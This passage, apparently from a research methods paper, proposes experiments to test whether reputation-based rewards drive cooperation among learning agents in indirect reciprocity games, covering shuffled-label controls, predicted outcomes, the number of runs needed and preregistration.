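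McKee and colleagues had a similar problem in Clean Up, where making agents anonymous also changed the penalties in their reward.

Shuffling the labels avoids this. Before each round, the program randomly redistributes the labels among all 100 agents. A donor sees its partner's new label, and the judge uses the same label to assess the donor. A donor can therefore still earn a good reputation by helping partners labelled good and refusing those labelled bad, but its own reputation no longer affects how others treat it.

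### Five rewards

Researchers would run each of the following rewards with true labels and with shuffled ones:

- No extra reward. This shows what the learners do with information alone.
- The level of reputation: λ if the agent's new reputation is good and 0 if it is bad. This is the reward under test.
- The change in reputation, using potential-based shaping. If it works as well as the level reward, the population may only have needed help in getting started, not payment for having good reputations.
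- Another agent's reputation: λ if a randomly chosen agent has a good reputation. The amounts resemble those under the level reward but do not depend on what the learner does. This control is necessary because extra reward can itself alter learning. At λ = 0.5, it can add up to 5 to a learner's estimates (0.5 ÷ 0.1), as much as a donation.
- A plain bonus for cooperating, whoever the partner is. If it has the same effect as the level reward, linking the payment to reputation added nothing.

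The plain bonus has to match the incentive under the level reward. If one judgement in 100 is wrong, helping a good partner instead of refusing raises the chance of a good reputation by 98 percentage points, so the plain bonus should be 0.98λ.

Ren and colleagues report no such control for LR2. They could add one by removing the judges and multiplying every defector's payoff by β. Image scoring produced almost as much cooperation as LR2's learned judgements, so this simpler reward might too.

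### Why the assessment rule matters

Under image scoring, the reputation reward and the plain bonus are the same reward. Ignoring errors, an agent would receive:

| What the agent did | Plain bonus | Reputation reward, image scoring | Reputation reward, stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good partner | λ | λ | λ |
| Helped a bad partner | λ | λ | 0 |
| Refused a good partner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
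| Refused a bad partner | 0 | 0 | λ |

An experiment can distinguish the reputation reward from the plain bonus only when the two give a learner different values, which under stern judging happens when the partner is bad. With shuffled labels and λ = 1.5, the reputation reward should teach agents to refuse to help partners labelled bad, while the plain bonus should teach them to help everyone.

### What each explanation predicts

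If only the reward matters, because learners never discover that others treat them according to their reputations, they should behave the same with true labels as with shuffled ones. If other agents' responses matter too, true labels should make a difference wherever the reward alone is too small to change what learners do.

Each table entry gives the learners' cooperation rate, their discrimination score and their average environment reward per round. The figures exclude the effects of exploration and judging errors. Learners that always defect still earn a little reward, because they get a good label whenever they refuse a bad partner, and the programmed agents then help them.

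| Extra reward | Shuffled labels, or true labels if only the reward matters | True labels, if responses matter too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0, 0.3–0.4 | 0%, 0, 0.3 |
| None, with 30 programmed discriminators | 0%, 0, 0.6–0.9 | 100%, 1, 4 |
| Level of reputation, λ = 0.5 | 0%, 0, 0.3–0.4 | 100%, 1, 4 |
| Level of reputation, λ = 1.5 | 100%, 1, 4 | 100%, 1, 4 |
| Change in reputation, either λ | 0%, 0, 0.3–0.4 | 0%, 0, 0.3, or 100%, 1, 4 |
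| Another agent's reputation, either λ | 0%, 0, 0.3–0.4 | 0%, 0, 0.3 |
| Plain bonus, λ = 0.5 | 0%, 0, 0.3–0.4 | 100%, 1, 4 |
| Plain bonus, λ = 1.5 | 100%, 0, 4 | 100%, 1, 4 |

The most important comparison is between true and shuffled labels for the level reward at λ = 0.5. The two explanations predict the same result at λ = 1.5, even for discrimination, because stern judging rewards agents for discriminating.

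The run with 30 programmed discriminators tests whether the learners can learn what a reputation is worth. The responses in that run are worth about 1.36, so a competent learner should cooperate without any extra reward.

With true labels, the reward for changes in reputation could result in either defection or cooperation. It leaves defection stable while only 15% of agents discriminate, but it may temporarily lead enough learners to try discriminating. If more than 22% of the population discriminates before the effect fades, cooperation can continue.

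If responses matter, a plain bonus of 0.5 should work as well as a reputation reward of the same size. That result would show that the reward the designer adds does not have to depend on reputation. It would not count against the mechanism claim, because the bonus would still be too small to work without the responses.

### Reversing the labels

A further test would give defectors the good label, so that the reward conflicts with the other agents' responses. Stern judging would not work for this test because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout the rule leaves it unchanged. This symmetry explains why some of the learners studied by Anastassacos and colleagues could settle on helping only partners with bad reputations.

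Exchanging the labels does change simple standing, which normally gives a bad label only for refusing to help a good partner. After the exchange, it gives a good label only for refusing to help a partner labelled bad, so cooperators have bad labels. The programmed agents would then help only partners labelled bad.

At λ = 1.5, a learner that helps a partner labelled bad loses 1 and gives up a reward of 1.5, but can expect later help worth 4.5q, where q is the share of agents that discriminate. If responses matter, learners should cooperate once q exceeds 56%, despite the reward for defecting. With 70 programmed discriminators, they would gain about 0.7 by cooperating. If only the reward matters, they should defect however many discriminators there are. Successful learners would have a discrimination score of −1, since they help partners labelled bad and refuse those labelled good.

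### Removing the reward

The researchers would next remove the reward from populations that had learned to cooperate, replace the programmed agents with defecting learners, and continue training. Cooperation should collapse with shuffled labels. With true labels, even agents trained at λ = 1.5 should keep cooperating, because by refusing a good partner they would lose later help worth about 3.8.

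The follow-up has to be long enough to show whether cooperation lasts. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) repeated a well-known simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which agents could punish defectors and anyone who failed to punish them. Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations, and a norm of cooperation took hold every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for a million generations. They also found cooperation after 100 generations in almost every run, but the norm usually collapsed over the longer period.

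Cooperation in the populations with shuffled labels no longer has any support, so the time it takes to disappear can help researchers decide when to stop the experiment. If it takes 10,000 rounds, for example, researchers should follow the other populations for perhaps 100,000.

### Adding agents that never had the reward

The last follow-up would add one new learner to each trained population. The original agents would keep their reward, while the newcomer would learn only from its game payoff.

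With true labels, a newcomer that always refuses good partners soon gets a bad reputation and earns almost nothing, while the agents around it earn about 4 per round, so it should learn to cooperate. With shuffled labels, its reputation doesn't affect how others treat it. It can earn about 5 per round by accepting help and giving none, so it should continue to defect. Researchers should report the newcomer's environment reward separately from that of the original agents.

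### Results that would not settle the question

If learners defect at λ = 0.5 with true labels, researchers should look at the run with 30 programmed discriminators before drawing a conclusion. If the learners also defect there, that would mean the learning algorithm can't discover the value of a reputation. If they cooperate there, the small gain of 0.18 at λ = 0.5 may have been too hard to detect amid random variation in reward. A somewhat larger λ, still below 1, would make the test easier.

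If learners cooperate at λ = 0.5 with shuffled labels too, neither explanation predicts the result. They lose 0.5 each time they help, so they have probably overestimated the benefit of cooperating, as Geng and colleagues' optimistic learners did. Comparing their estimates with the rewards they received would reveal any overestimate.

High cooperation with a low discrimination score would support only part of the mechanism claim. The learners might be responding to the programmed agents without responding to anyone's reputation themselves. They might also have met too few bad partners to learn how to treat them. Each learner's table has only eight entries, so researchers can read its policy directly instead of waiting for it to meet a bad partner.

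If learners cooperated when given true labels and no extra reward, that would mean more of them than expected had begun to discriminate by chance. Information would then have been enough, and the reward unnecessary in this game.

### How many runs

The run is the unit to count here, because the 85 learners in a population influence one another. Ren and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, Song and colleagues six times, and Anastassacos and colleagues 20 times. If every run of a condition ends in cooperation, the results still leave room for an occasional failure:

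| Runs, all successful | Highest failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of a learning algorithm that fails badly in about 5% of runs. An experiment with ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. In that example, about 20 runs were enough to reveal the variation and 30 to estimate the average accurately.

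Social dilemmas are especially prone to this problem because a population may end up either cooperating or defecting. LR2's average cooperation rate of 0.82 at T = 1.30 could mean that all five runs were close to 0.82, or that four reached full cooperation and one reached only 0.10. A designer would want to know which, so researchers should publish the result of every run as well as the average.

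The number of runs also depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on training models with reinforcement learning, calculates the runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If results typically vary by five percentage points between runs, each condition needs 16 runs to detect a difference of five points and about 99 to detect a difference of two. LR2's advantage over image scoring at T = 1.30 was two points, which five runs could not establish even if their results typically varied by only five points.

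When runs end in either full cooperation or full defection, the standard deviation can reach 50 points. The same calculation then requires 44 runs per condition to detect a difference of 30 points, so 50 would be reasonable. The nine combinations of reward and size, plus the run with 30 programmed discriminators, make ten setups. Testing each setup with two kinds of label gives 20 conditions before the follow-ups, or 1,000 runs in total. That should be feasible for learners with eight-entry tables, though not for agents with large neural networks.

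### What to fix in advance

Before the main runs, the researchers should publish the payoffs, the values of λ, the assessment rule, the length of training and the comparison that will decide between the explanations. They should also define success, for example as learners helping good partners at least 90% of the time during the last tenth of training.

Choosing the settings after seeing the results can change the conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of four algorithms on 14 maps from the video game StarCraft. One algorithm was the best over all 14 maps, but on six of them it was no better than one of the others. A researcher who tried many temptation payoffs could likewise report only those where the reputation reward performed well.

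Payoffs can also build in a result without anyone intending it. In Axelrod's model, an agent could gain at most 3 per round by defecting, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for failing to punish to a tenth, along with the punisher's own loss from imposing it, the norm quickly collapsed.

Researchers will need pilot runs to choose a learning rate. They should use different random seeds for the pilots than for the main experiment, and report what they learned. *GARDEN* (2026), a study of automated reward design for cooperating agents, is a useful precedent. It trained agents with every reward on the same ten seeds, and disclosed that pilot runs had included one of its test scenarios. It also points out that repeated training with a chosen reward does not show how much results would vary if the search for that reward were repeated.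 If researchers try 20 reputation rewards and keep the best, 50 more runs with that reward will not show how often the search would fail.

The report of the experiment should give the exact reward formula and show the learners' cooperation separately from the programmed agents'. It should also exclude the designer's bonus from the environment reward. Otherwise, agents could appear to benefit from cooperating when their higher reward came only from the bonus.

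Finally, the researchers should repeat the main comparison with a different exploration rate, population size and learning algorithm. These can affect cooperation as much as the reward does. LR2 agents normally receive a bonus for varying their choices, and this bonus shrinks during training. When Ren and colleagues removed it but left the reputation reward unchanged, cooperation at T = 1.30 fell from 82% to 16%.

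Agents built on language models would need further checks, because their training data may already contain the expected result. A model trained on text about indirect reciprocity might reward good reputations without learning from any payoff, so the shuffled labels alone would not show where its cooperation came from. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to an experiment in which such agents converged on shared conventions. The agents may have recognised the coordination game from their training data, and the paper suggests asking them whether they recognise it. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) adds that results can depend on the wording of the prompt.
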